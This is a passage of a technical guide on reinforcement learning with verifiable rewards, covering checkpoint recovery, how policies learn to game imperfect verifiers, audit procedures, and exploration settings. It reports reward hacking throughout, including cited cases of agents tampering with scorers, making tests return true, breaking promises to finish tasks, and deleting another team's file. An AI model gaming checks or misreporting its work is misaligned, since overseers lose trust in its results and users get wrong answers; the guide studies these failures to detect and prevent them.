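| Clipping occurs on the first update of a batch | Different temperatures, or numerical mismatch | Compare both programs' probabilities at identical weights |

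A single symptom can be misleading. Longer responses, for example, may result from better reasoning. Changes in two or three logged metrics at the same time are a better reason to intervene. Changing one setting at a time then helps show what caused any improvement.

### When to go back to a checkpoint

If entropy is drifting but most groups still have mixed outcomes and held-out accuracy is steady, the trainer can adjust the settings and continue. Returning to an earlier checkpoint is better if almost every group fails, the text has become incoherent, or reward has fallen after a spike in the gradient norm. *RAGEN* treats such spikes as a sign of irreversible collapse. A policy that has lost its entropy is also a poor starting point for further training.

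The right checkpoint to restore is usually one saved before the first warning, rather than the last one before reward fell. In the GRPO run with recomputed probabilities, reward partly recovered between two declines, so a checkpoint from that recovery would have looked healthy even though the run was still heading for collapse. The trainer should restore the optimiser's running averages from the same checkpoint, because later averages include the large gradients from the failure.

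Restarting with the same settings will probably lead to the same failure, so the trainer should first look for a likely cause in the logs and change it. If the logs don't show one, lowering the learning rate and making one update per batch are sensible first choices. The restarted run should continue well past the step where the old one failed before anyone concludes that the change worked.

Checkpoints have to be frequent enough to make this possible. The Clip-Cov run went from normal accuracy to almost none within 400 steps, so saving and testing the model every 100 steps would have left several intermediate versions to choose from.

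## Telling learning from gaming of the checker

A model can learn the wrong behavior even if its entropy is maintained and training shows no sign of instability. RLVR reinforces any response the verifier accepts, and most verifiers accept some wrong ones. For example, a program may pass the available tests but fail on other inputs. If such responses become more common, reward rises while performance on the intended task stalls or falls.

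### How a fixed verifier comes to be gamed

The earlier three-token example shows this with one change. Suppose the common token, with probability 0.90, leads to a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and only the rare token, with probability 0.01, leads to a correct one. The rewards are the same as before, so the update is the same. It raises expected reward from 0.91 to 0.922 but lowers the share of correct answers from 1% to 0.94%.

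Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give the general condition for a verifier that never rejects a correct response. Let p be the share of responses that the verifier accepts, and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The share of correct responses is then p × (1 − q). It falls while reward rises whenever

p × (growth rate of q) > (1 − q) × (growth rate of p)

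The left side is the correctness lost as a larger share of accepted responses is wrong, and the right side is the correctness gained as the verifier accepts more responses. Suppose the verifier accepts 60% of responses and 30% of those are wrong (q = 0.3), so 42% of all responses are correct. If acceptance rises by one percentage point and q stays the same, correctness rises by 0.7 points. Correctness therefore falls if q rises by more than 0.7/0.6, or about 1.2 points, while acceptance rises by one point.

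Whether q rises depends on how the three kinds of response share the network's parameters. Let s_C, s_E and s_R be the gradients of the log-probability of correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses. Then q grows when

(s_E − s_C) · (s_C − s_R) + q × |s_E − s_C|² > 0

The second term is never negative, and it reflects how accepted errors contribute to the update in proportion to how common they already are. The first term is positive when the change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours errors over correct responses. If each kind of response is a single token with its own logit, the first term is −1 and the second is 2q, so errors' share of accepted responses grows only once it exceeds half. In a real network, the first term can be positive, and errors can then grow from a small share.

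In the paper's simulations of a simple one-step task, correctness fell from the start when half of the accepted responses were wrong, and kept rising when 10% were wrong. With 30% wrong at the start, correctness rose and then fell, so an early checkpoint would have looked healthy.

### What the training log cannot show

The two versions of the three-token example produce identical logs, although the common token is correct in one and wrong in the other. Moya and colleagues generalize this result to a monitor with access to every prompt, response, verdict, parameter and gradient, which is enough to compute entropy, clipping and everything else a trainer normally logs. Even with this record, the monitor cannot distinguish a run in which the verifier accepts wrong responses from one in which it does not, because the verdicts are the same in both. Even if the trainer knows that errors exist,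 there is no guaranteed way to determine from the record whether a particular accepted response is correct. No correction based on the record alone, including a KL penalty, can guarantee fewer errors without risking the loss of correct responses.

These results concern guarantees across every way of labelling accepted responses as right or wrong. The theorem means that a healthy-looking log is no evidence that the accepted answers are right. Reading rollouts can still help, because a person who knows mathematics can judge a derivation using information that the verifier never had.

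Moya and colleagues propose supplying the missing information by auditing whether accepted responses are correct. Their method lowers the probability of the errors found in audits, after removing the part of this update that would change overall acceptance. They tested it on Qwen2-0.5B with a task that replaces digits according to given rules, using a verifier that checked only the last two digits. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The share of correct responses was 97.2% with audits of every accepted response and 95.2% with audits of a random quarter of them.

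The result for a one-quarter audit is the useful one, because a trainer who can audit everything already has a better verifier. The set-up also made gaming unusually easy, because every prompt contained a wrong answer with the right last two digits, and the team had first trained the model on a mixture in which 30% of the examples were wrong answers that the checker accepts. Real audits would also contain mistakes.

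### Shortcuts that work on every problem

Models can find such shortcuts without being shown them. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains, some going east and some west, and asked for a rule that separates them, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". A lenient verifier tests only whether the answer gives the right direction for each train in the prompt, so a model can satisfy it by listing each train's direction ("train 0 goes east, train 1 goes east"). To catch such lists, the team renamed the trains and cars, kept their properties, and tested the same answer again, so that only a real rule would still work.

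Out of 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 gave 4 answers that passed only the lenient verifier, GPT-5 mini gave more than 80 at high reasoning effort, and GPT-5 nano gave 368. On the hardest 250 tasks, GPT-5 nano found a valid rule for 3% and gamed the verifier on another 74%. It would have scored about 77% under the lenient verifier, well above GPT-5, which solved half of these tasks and gamed only one.

The paper describes these shortcuts as specific to models trained with RLVR, because the GPT-4 and Ministral models produced none. That comparison is weak because two of the three Olmo models, which were trained with RLVR, also produced none, and because Helff and colleagues had to presume how OpenAI trained its models.

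Their controlled experiment is much stronger evidence. They trained Olmo-3-7B twice for about 500 steps, once with the lenient verifier as the reward and once with the renaming test, and changed nothing else. In the lenient run, the lenient and renaming scores rose together until about step 250. The lenient score then kept climbing while the renaming score levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points on a ten-point scale. In the run rewarded by the renaming test, the gap stayed near zero. There was only one run of each kind, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to chance.

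### Which verifier errors do the damage

A verifier's error rate alone does not show which kinds of error a policy will exploit. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, using a task where a program can compute the true score of every response. The model sees a request that a set of access rules allows or blocks, and must explain which of the request's ten features decided the outcome. The program, which serves as the exact verifier, penalises both missing and unnecessary features.

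The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against several degraded verifiers, while the exact verifier scored every rollout in the background. Before training, they measured each degraded verifier's selection error, the probability that it scores the worse of two explanations higher, counting ties as half. The true score started at 0.731. Where the table gives two numbers, they come from two seeds.

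| Verifier used in training | Selection error | Its own score at the end | True score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.93, 0.89 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Are the cited features sufficient? | 0.208 | 1.00, 0.99 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Are the important features included? | 0.132 | 1.00 | 0.692 |
| Is the decision right? | 0.504 | 1.00 | 0.714 |
| Exact with 5% random noise | 0.043 | 0.81 | 0.821 |
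| Exact with 15% random noise | 0.143 | 0.52, 0.35 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Exact with 30% random noise | 0.308 | 0.46 | 0.641 |
| Exact with one access rule missing | – | 0.62, 0.46 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | 0.090 | 1.00 | 0.865 |

(The judge's selection error comes from the training cases, the others from a separate set of probes.)

The second and third verifiers have no penalty for superfluous features, so the policy padded its explanations. With the sufficiency check, the average number of cited features grew from between five and six to about eight, and one late explanation cited eight features where three decided the case. The padding did not show in the word count. The check on the decision alone failed because it gave nearly every response full marks, which left 137 of the 150 steps with no learning signal. The verifier with a missing rule scored the explanations far too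 low, but it still ranked them almost correctly and did no measurable harm.

Four runs ended with a perfect score from their own verifier, but their true scores ranged from 0.667 to 0.865. This illustrates the theorem, since the trainer could not have determined from the reward curve which of the four had improved.

Arunkumar and colleagues recommend a pessimistic verifier over an optimistic one because the optimistic verifier did 2.3 times as much damage for the same amount of selection error. However, the runs with 15% and 30% noise ended about as low as the padded runs. The better argument for pessimism is that the noisy verifiers' scores were visibly poor, whereas the optimistic verifiers' scores indicated success.

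The size of the loss in true score also varied greatly. When the team repeated the sufficiency experiment with other software, models and numerical formats, the true score ended below the exact control's in all ten runs, but by 0.02 to 0.10 instead of about 0.22. One model's loss was negligible from a weaker starting point but clear from a stronger one, which suggests that a policy has to be competent enough to find the shortcut. Measuring selection error in advance is therefore useful for choosing between verifiers, but much less useful for predicting the size of the loss.

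### Weak and strong judges

Outside mathematics and code, the verifier is often a language model that grades a response against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that prompt. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models from different companies graded the same responses, but its grades did not affect training.

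Every 25 steps, the team looked at the criteria for which the policy had newly earned credit and counted how many of these credits all three panel members rejected:

| Domain | Judge | Criteria wrongly credited before training | Wrong share of new credits during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | 10.3% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Science | Weak | 19.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Medicine | Strong | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
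| Science | Strong | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rise under the weak judge is the evidence of gaming, and it was about as large when the team trained models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The starting values alone are not evidence, because a judge that makes random mistakes will also produce some new wrong credits at each checkpoint.

On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the score of the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. The weak-judge run had over-optimised, as its training reward kept rising while its quality on the benchmark fell.

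Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in almost the same proportions, but the weak judge made them about seven times as often. They gave full credit when a response met only part of a compound requirement, credited claims that the response only implied, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific point.

### Errors that do not spread

Wrong answers that the checker accepts don't always become more common during training. Zhang (2026) tested this in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* using MBPP, a widely used set of short programming tasks with about three tests each, and MBPP+, which has about a hundred extra tests per task. Zhang fixed the main hypotheses and analyses in advance. Zhang then trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 tasks for 400 steps with five seeds, once with the original tests as the reward and once with the extra ones.

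The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward. On held-out tasks, which were always scored with the extra tests, the two groups of models differed by only 0.20 points (90% confidence interval −0.42 to +0.74). Throughout training, about 15% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, and this share did not grow when training continued to 800 steps. The lenient original tests therefore made training look better than it was without measurably harming the model.

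Training rewarded some wrong code. In about 12% of the groups where at least one program passed the original tests, every passing program failed the extra tests, and these suspect programs received all of the positive advantage. But the untrained models already made most of the same mistakes. On the task that produced the most of them, the 55 programs Zhang confirmed as wrong all differed from one another.

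The contrast with the other experiments probably arises because some shortcuts work on more prompts than others. Listing names or padding an explanation earns reward on every prompt, so the updates from all prompts push the shared network in the same direction. Exploiting an overlooked edge case in one programming task earns reward only on that task. The difference could also come from scale, because the model was small and the training run short. Nobody has yet varied how widely a shortcut applies while keeping the model and the length of training fixed.

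### When the second check has the same blind spot

All of these studies detect gaming by comparing two checks, so they miss any gaming that the second check also accepts. For example, an answer that described each eastbound train by its own combination of cars would pass the renaming test of Helff and colleagues, although it only lists the trains instead of giving a general rule. Testing the answer on new trains would catch this.

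Mahmoud and colleagues found a larger gap of this kind. Even when the policy was trained with the strong judge, frontier models grading with the rubric preferred it to the original model, while those grading without the rubric preferred the original. Training had made responses more complete but less factually correct, concise and relevant. The rubrics mostly gave credit for including certain content, so a response could score higher by saying more, including more that was false, and a better judge using the same rubric would not have detected the problem.

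A strict check can also reject correct programs. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests and confirmed that 48% were wrong. Most of the others failed because of faulty extra tests, invalid inputs, time limits or differences in convention. Counting every disagreement as gaming would have roughly doubled the apparent amount of gaming.

### A procedure

1. **Attack the verifier before training.** Write deliberately wrong responses and count how many it accepts. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026), a mathematics checker that took the first number in a response accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring a marked final answer cut this to 28, and a tighter numerical tolerance cut it to zero. For code, the fixes that mattered were ignoring printed output and adding hidden tests. Ray designed the responses to trigger known bugs, so the rates say little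 about ordinary rollouts, but the method takes no GPU time.

2. **Check what strictness costs.** Include unusual but correct responses in the same test. A stricter mathematics checker in Ray's study accepted none of 60 wrong answers, where the open-source tool math-verify accepted ten, but it could parse only 76 of 100 responses instead of 90. Correct answers that the verifier rejects receive negative advantages, which discourages valid approaches.

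3. **Find the prompts where the verifier leaks.** Sample about 16 responses per prompt from the starting model and score them with both the training verifier and a stricter check. In Zhang's experiment, this predicted which tasks would reward programs that fail the extra tests, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the tasks it flagged, 46% of rewarded programs failed them, compared with 2% on the rest. Repair or remove the worst prompts. For a verifier that gives graded scores, measure selection error on pairs of better and worse responses as well.

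4. **Build a check that the policy never trains on.** It should differ from the verifier in kind, for example hidden tests, renamed or regenerated problems, or judges without the rubric. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, suggests another option for agents, which is to plant shortcuts in some tasks so that a program can detect automatically when an agent takes one.

5. **Score the same responses with both checks at every checkpoint.** Comparing training reward with held-out accuracy mixes gaming with overfitting. Scoring one set of responses to held-out problems twice separates them:

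| Training verifier, held-out problems | Independent check, same responses | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises equally | Learning |
| Rises | Flat or falling | Gaming |
| Flat, while training reward rises | Flat | Overfitting to the training prompts |
| Flat or falling | Rises | The verifier rejects correct answers |

6. **Read a random sample of accepted responses.** If 60 contain no errors, the true error rate could still be almost 5%. With 300, the limit is 1%. Read some responses on which the two checks disagree too, because either check may be the one at fault.

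7. **Stop when the scores part.** On 300 responses, a 5% gap has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so a rise from 5% to 10% is unlikely to be noise, and two such checkpoints in a row are reason enough to stop. If the independent check is too expensive to run often, Mahmoud and colleagues offer a cheaper signal for rubrics. They sample responses with the rubric in the prompt and measure how much less likely the policy finds them without it. In all four of their runs, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. That is close enough to tell a trainer when to run the full check.

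8. **Repair the verifier and go back to a checkpoint from before the gap opened.** A badly gamed policy, like the one in the digit experiment, gives correct answers too rarely for the repaired verifier to have much to reinforce.

The independent check loses its value if the trainer uses it to choose among many runs or adds it to the reward. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that selecting against observed gaming may favour models whose gaming is harder to see. A trainer who expects to use the check to make many such choices should reserve a second check for the final model only. The control run with random rewards, described earlier, instead tests how much of a gain depends on the verifier.

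### Cheating by deployed models

Released models still take shortcuts, some much more often than others. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating means tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using. The table combines the tracker's figures with those in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results.

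| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, so the order of the first four models could depend on a single scenario. The gap between the top and the bottom of the table is far too large to come from one scenario. The rates describe finished models and do not show how much of the cheating came from reinforcement learning.

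Cheating rates also depend heavily on the tasks. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at cybersecurity challenges. Without a warning against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the challenges but solved only 26.1% honestly. The strictest warning reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% of attempts, but eight models still passed some challenges by cheating. Most published rates are probably too low, because the monitors miss cases. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, calls its own figures lower bounds for this reason, and the US standards institute NIST gives a similar warning.

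Cheating can also spread between agents that see each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with six frontier models in which agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted. A third of the agents cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work, compared with 94% of those that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected", so training systems in which agents share a record need to remove gamed solutions from it.

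Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had both named their reinforcement learning environments as a source of the problem. That month, Anthropic wrote that reward hacking in training becomes harder to reduce as models advance, and that it was repairing or removing environments that encourage misbehaviour. Its pre-release checks had not revealed how severe the misbehaviour was.

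## Deciding how much exploration an imperfect checker allows

Wider exploration makes the policy more likely to sample an exploit, meaning a wrong response that the verifier accepts. It also keeps the policy sampling correct solutions that might otherwise disappear as an exploit becomes dominant. Which effect is stronger depends largely on how often the policy produces the exploit and the correct solutions when training starts.

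### The more common accepted response wins

The three-token example works in both directions. When the common token is the exploit, the correct solution fades, as the previous section showed. When the rare token is the exploit, the update makes it rarer still, so collapse protects the policy. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, give the rule for a single prompt. If two accepted responses have probabilities π₁ and π₂, and the verifier accepts a share V of all responses, then

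growth rate of π₁/π₂ ∝ (π₁ − π₂) × (1 − V)

The more common of the two extends its lead, and does so fastest while the verifier still rejects many responses. The table applies this rule to a prompt with one correct answer, one exploit and one rejected answer, as the acceptance rate rises from 50% to 99%.

| Exploit's share of accepted responses, start | Same share, end | True accuracy, start | True accuracy, end |
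|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 45% | 98% |
| 40% | 17% | 30% | 82% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 60% | 83% | 20% | 17% |
| 90% | 99% | 5% | 1% |

Reward rises from 50% to 99% in every row. The middle row is an unstable balance that sampling noise would tip one way or the other in real training.

Suppose the trainer uses a method that preserves variety so well that the mix of accepted responses never changes. If the exploit starts with a 60% share, true accuracy ends at 40% instead of 17%. If it starts with 40%, true accuracy ends at 59% instead of 82%. Preserving variety therefore raises final accuracy when the exploit starts ahead and lowers it when the correct answer does.

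The policy that maximises reward minus a KL penalty multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(reward/β), where β is the penalty's coefficient, and rescales the results. All accepted responses get the same factor, so training raises their total probability without changing their relative proportions. Li and colleagues tested the penalty on a small model whose exploits each worked on only one prompt. Training without the penalty cut the exploits' share of accepted responses by about ten percentage points and reached 97.8% accuracy. With a penalty of 0.3, the share stayed where it had started and accuracy reached only 82.1%.

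### Finding a rare exploit

A policy can't learn an exploit that it never samples. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* (2026) makes the general point that exploration determines which behaviour the reward function ever evaluates. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turn this into a number they call exposure:

exposure = responses per step × chance of sampling the pattern × chance that the verifier accepts it

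They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, with another language model judging the answers. Some language models used as judges accept empty responses, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". They first fine-tuned the policy on its own correct answers, replacing some of them with 14 such patterns at different rates, and then ran GRPO for 300 steps.

In all 12 main runs where the policy learned an exploit, it first learned the one with the highest exposure. The exploit that the judge accepted most often was learned first in only six of those runs. Doubling an exploit's exposure roughly halved the time the policy took to learn it.

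In the main runs, the policy learned no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 rewarded responses per step. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that the policy samples 1% of the time and the judge accepts 61% of the time has an exposure of 1.56. If a higher temperature doubled the pattern's frequency, its exposure would rise to 3.12. More exploration could therefore turn a harmless flaw in the judge into an exploit that the policy learns within the same number of steps.

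But a modest rise in temperature can push exposure past the threshold of 1.92 only if the policy is already close to it. Before the fine-tuning, only 19 of 174,760 responses matched any of the 14 patterns. Even if a judge had accepted all 19, exposure would have been below 0.03, about 70 times too low, and no exploit took hold in the runs without seeding. Such a rise would not close that gap in 300 steps. An exploit might still take hold in a much longer run, because the threshold comes from 300-step runs and isn't a general constant.

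Difficulty mattered as much as frequency. Exploits took hold in 12 of the 21 seeded runs on hard problems and in none on easy ones. On a hard prompt, an accepted exploit is often the only success in its group, so it receives a large advantage. The base model also solved the hard problems only 17% of the time, compared with 76% for the easy ones, so an exploit accepted 61% of the time is more likely to succeed than an honest attempt only on the hard problems. Pass@k training and extra weight for rare successes are meant to help with hard prompts, but they would also strengthen these exploits.

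Variety still matters after the first exploit has taken hold. In four runs, Lyu and colleagues seeded two patterns, and the policy first adopted the more common one, which the verifier accepted less often. In three of these runs, the other pattern later replaced it, although its exposure before training was only 0.89 to 1.46, below the lowest value that had led to an exploit in the main runs. In the fourth, the better exploit had already disappeared from the policy's outputs, so the first one stayed. Collapse can lock in whichever exploit the policy finds first, while continued exploration lets it move on to something the verifier accepts more reliably, which could be a correct solution but in these runs was a better exploit.

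### Exploits that work on many prompts

The rule for a single prompt leaves out the parameters that all prompts share. The previous section suggested that shortcuts spread when they work on many prompts. Li and colleagues tested this idea, though only on a tiny model.

Their transformer has about 100,000 parameters and learns to multiply single digits. The task has 64 prompts and 100 possible answers, few enough to compute every probability exactly. The verifier accepts the correct answer and one wrong answer for each prompt. The team kept this error rate fixed and varied how many prompts shared the same wrong answer.

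Before training, about 13% of accepted responses were wrong. Training reduced this fraction to 2.5% when each prompt had its own accepted wrong answer. When all 64 prompts shared the same wrong answer, the fraction ended at 16%, with large differences between seeds. At three times the learning rate, it rose by 60 points with a shared wrong answer but still fell with separate ones. Under ordinary GRPO with groups of eight, it rose by 66 points with a shared wrong answer and fell by 10 with separate ones. When each prompt had its own copy of the network, the number of prompts sharing a wrong answer no longer mattered.

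Training raises a wrong answer's probability across prompts when the verifier accepts it on one prompt, and lowers it when the verifier rejects it. The size of each effect depends on how often the model gives that answer on that prompt. As a rough guide, an exploit grows if the share of its total probability that falls on prompts where the verifier accepts it exceeds the policy's current pass rate. If that share is 30%, the exploit tends to grow while the verifier accepts 20% of all responses and to shrink once it accepts 60%. Other influences in the experiment were about as large, so this comparison indicates a direction but not a precise threshold. It suggests that exploration is riskiest early in training and on hard prompts, when the pass rate is low.

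The paper's most practical experiment compares two repairs to the verifier. The model started with one wrong answer shared by all prompts and another that differed from prompt to prompt. One repair removed the shared answer and the other removed all the prompt-specific ones, so both eliminated the same number of errors. After training, true accuracy was 98.7% with the first repair and 90.9% with the second, a gap of 8 points that grew to 38 at three times the learning rate. The verifier's reward was above 97% in every case, so someone reading the training log would not have seen the difference.

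About 32 of the 38 points seem to come from shared parameters. At the lower learning rate, their contribution was only about 2 points and could have been zero. The team also planted the exploits as single two-digit strings, whereas a language model's shortcuts vary in wording. The experiment shows that sharing parameters can have this effect, but not how large the effect would be in a real run.

### The missing experiment

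No published experiment seems to have varied exploration under a fixed, imperfect verifier and measured gaming directly. Several come close.

- *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) trained models on their own certainty and varied the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.2. Performance degraded to a similar level at all three settings, so extra exploration did not prevent gaming. But a reward for certainty penalises variety directly, which a verifier does not.
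- *SimHack* (2026) predicts when gaming will begin. Its tests changed the number of rollouts, the learning rate, the model size and the order of the prompts one at a time, and the simulations followed the resulting shifts in onset. More rollouts give the policy more chances to find an exploit, but they don't make each sample more varied.
- *Countdown-Code* (2026) shows what a narrowed exploit looks like. A 7-billion-parameter model that had been fine-tuned before reinforcement learning always cheated in the same way, by making the test function return "true". It cheated in 96.3% of attempts when it always chose its likeliest token and in 85.0% at a temperature of 1. This was a test of the finished model, so it doesn't show what a higher temperature does during training.
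- In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played ten games of Wordle in a row with the solution hidden where they could find it. They often needed several games to discover the shortcut, and after using it once they almost always used it again. The models' weights did not change, so this is only an analogy for training.

A direct test would start from one checkpoint and try every combination of three factors: ordinary or wider exploration, an exploit that is rarer or more common than the correct solution, and an exploit that works on one prompt or on all of them. With five seeds each, the eight combinations need 40 runs, slightly fewer than Lyu and colleagues ran. Ten more runs with an exact verifier would show the effect of the exploration setting alone. Every run should use the same number of rollouts, and a hidden exact check should score all of them.

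The outcomes to record are the step at which the exploit takes hold, its final share of accepted responses, and true mean@k and pass@k on held-out problems. If the account above is right, wider exploration should make a rare exploit take hold earlier, especially one that works everywhere. It should also slow the loss of correct solutions when the exploit starts out ahead. A raised clipping bound and a higher temperature are worth testing separately, because raising the bound only helps tokens that have already been rewarded, while raising the temperature makes all unlikely tokens more frequent.

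### Learning to seek reward in general

The exploit that works on the most prompts is a general habit of working out what the grader rewards and producing it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, gives a mathematical framework for why traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that more varied training, with compute held fixed, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. If a run spreads 1,000 updates over ten environments, a trick that works in only one can benefit from 100 updates. With 100 environments, it can benefit from ten. A strategy that works everywhere can benefit from all 1,000 in both cases. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare.

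This argument is about variety in the tasks rather than in the policy's samples. But the two can interact, because training can reinforce reasoning about the grader only after the policy samples it.

There is some evidence that reward-seeking grows during training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of a model on invented documents about what its grader and its developer prefer. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and the developer wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. If each copy's behavior shifts toward what it was taught the grader prefers, the model is sensitive to what it believes will be rewarded.

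The team applied this to checkpoints from the training of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a certain tool and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded task completion, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. On average, the late checkpoint also used the coding style that the grader supposedly rewarded more often than the early one did, but on two of the four main coding tests the increase was smaller and the evidence was mixed.

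Training on reward gaming had a similar effect. In the open model gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after such training. In Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15.

The effect did not appear when vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce it on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR. This was a course project on one model, so it is weak evidence against the o3 results, but it does suggest that RLVR doesn't always produce reward-seeking. A model can still learn a particular exploit without a general tendency to follow the grader. Helff and colleagues got an Olmo 3 model to game their lenient verifier.

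A model might also deliberately limit its exploration to influence what it learns in training. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) examines this possibility.

### Choosing a level of exploration

Before widening exploration, a trainer can estimate exposure to verifier errors by sampling responses from the starting policy. Lyu and colleagues needed 4,000 responses for this, about 5% of the number generated in one of their runs. The samples should use the temperature planned for training, and an independent check should identify the wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Grouping these answers by pattern shows which patterns recur across prompts.

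| Wrong answers that the verifier accepts | Likely effect of wider exploration | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|
| Rare, and different on each prompt | Finds more of them, but other prompts tend to push them down | Widen exploration and keep auditing |
| Rare, but one pattern works almost everywhere | Brings the takeover forward | Repair that flaw first |
| More common than correct answers | Slows the loss of correct answers but doesn't reverse it | Repair the verifier or replace the prompts |

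A sample of 4,000 responses will miss some rare patterns. If the policy produces an exploit once in 5,000 responses, there is a 45% chance that the sample contains none. A run of 3,000 steps with 256 responses each would still contain about 150. Long runs therefore need repeat audits at later checkpoints, particularly after the temperature changes or the prompts get harder.

A run that mixes tasks with exact checks and tasks scored by a language-model judge can use different exploration settings for each. A higher temperature and extra weight for rare successes are safer where a program can confirm the answer. On judged tasks, the trainer can start with ordinary sampling and easier prompts, and increase exploration only while the score on the independent check keeps rising with the reward.
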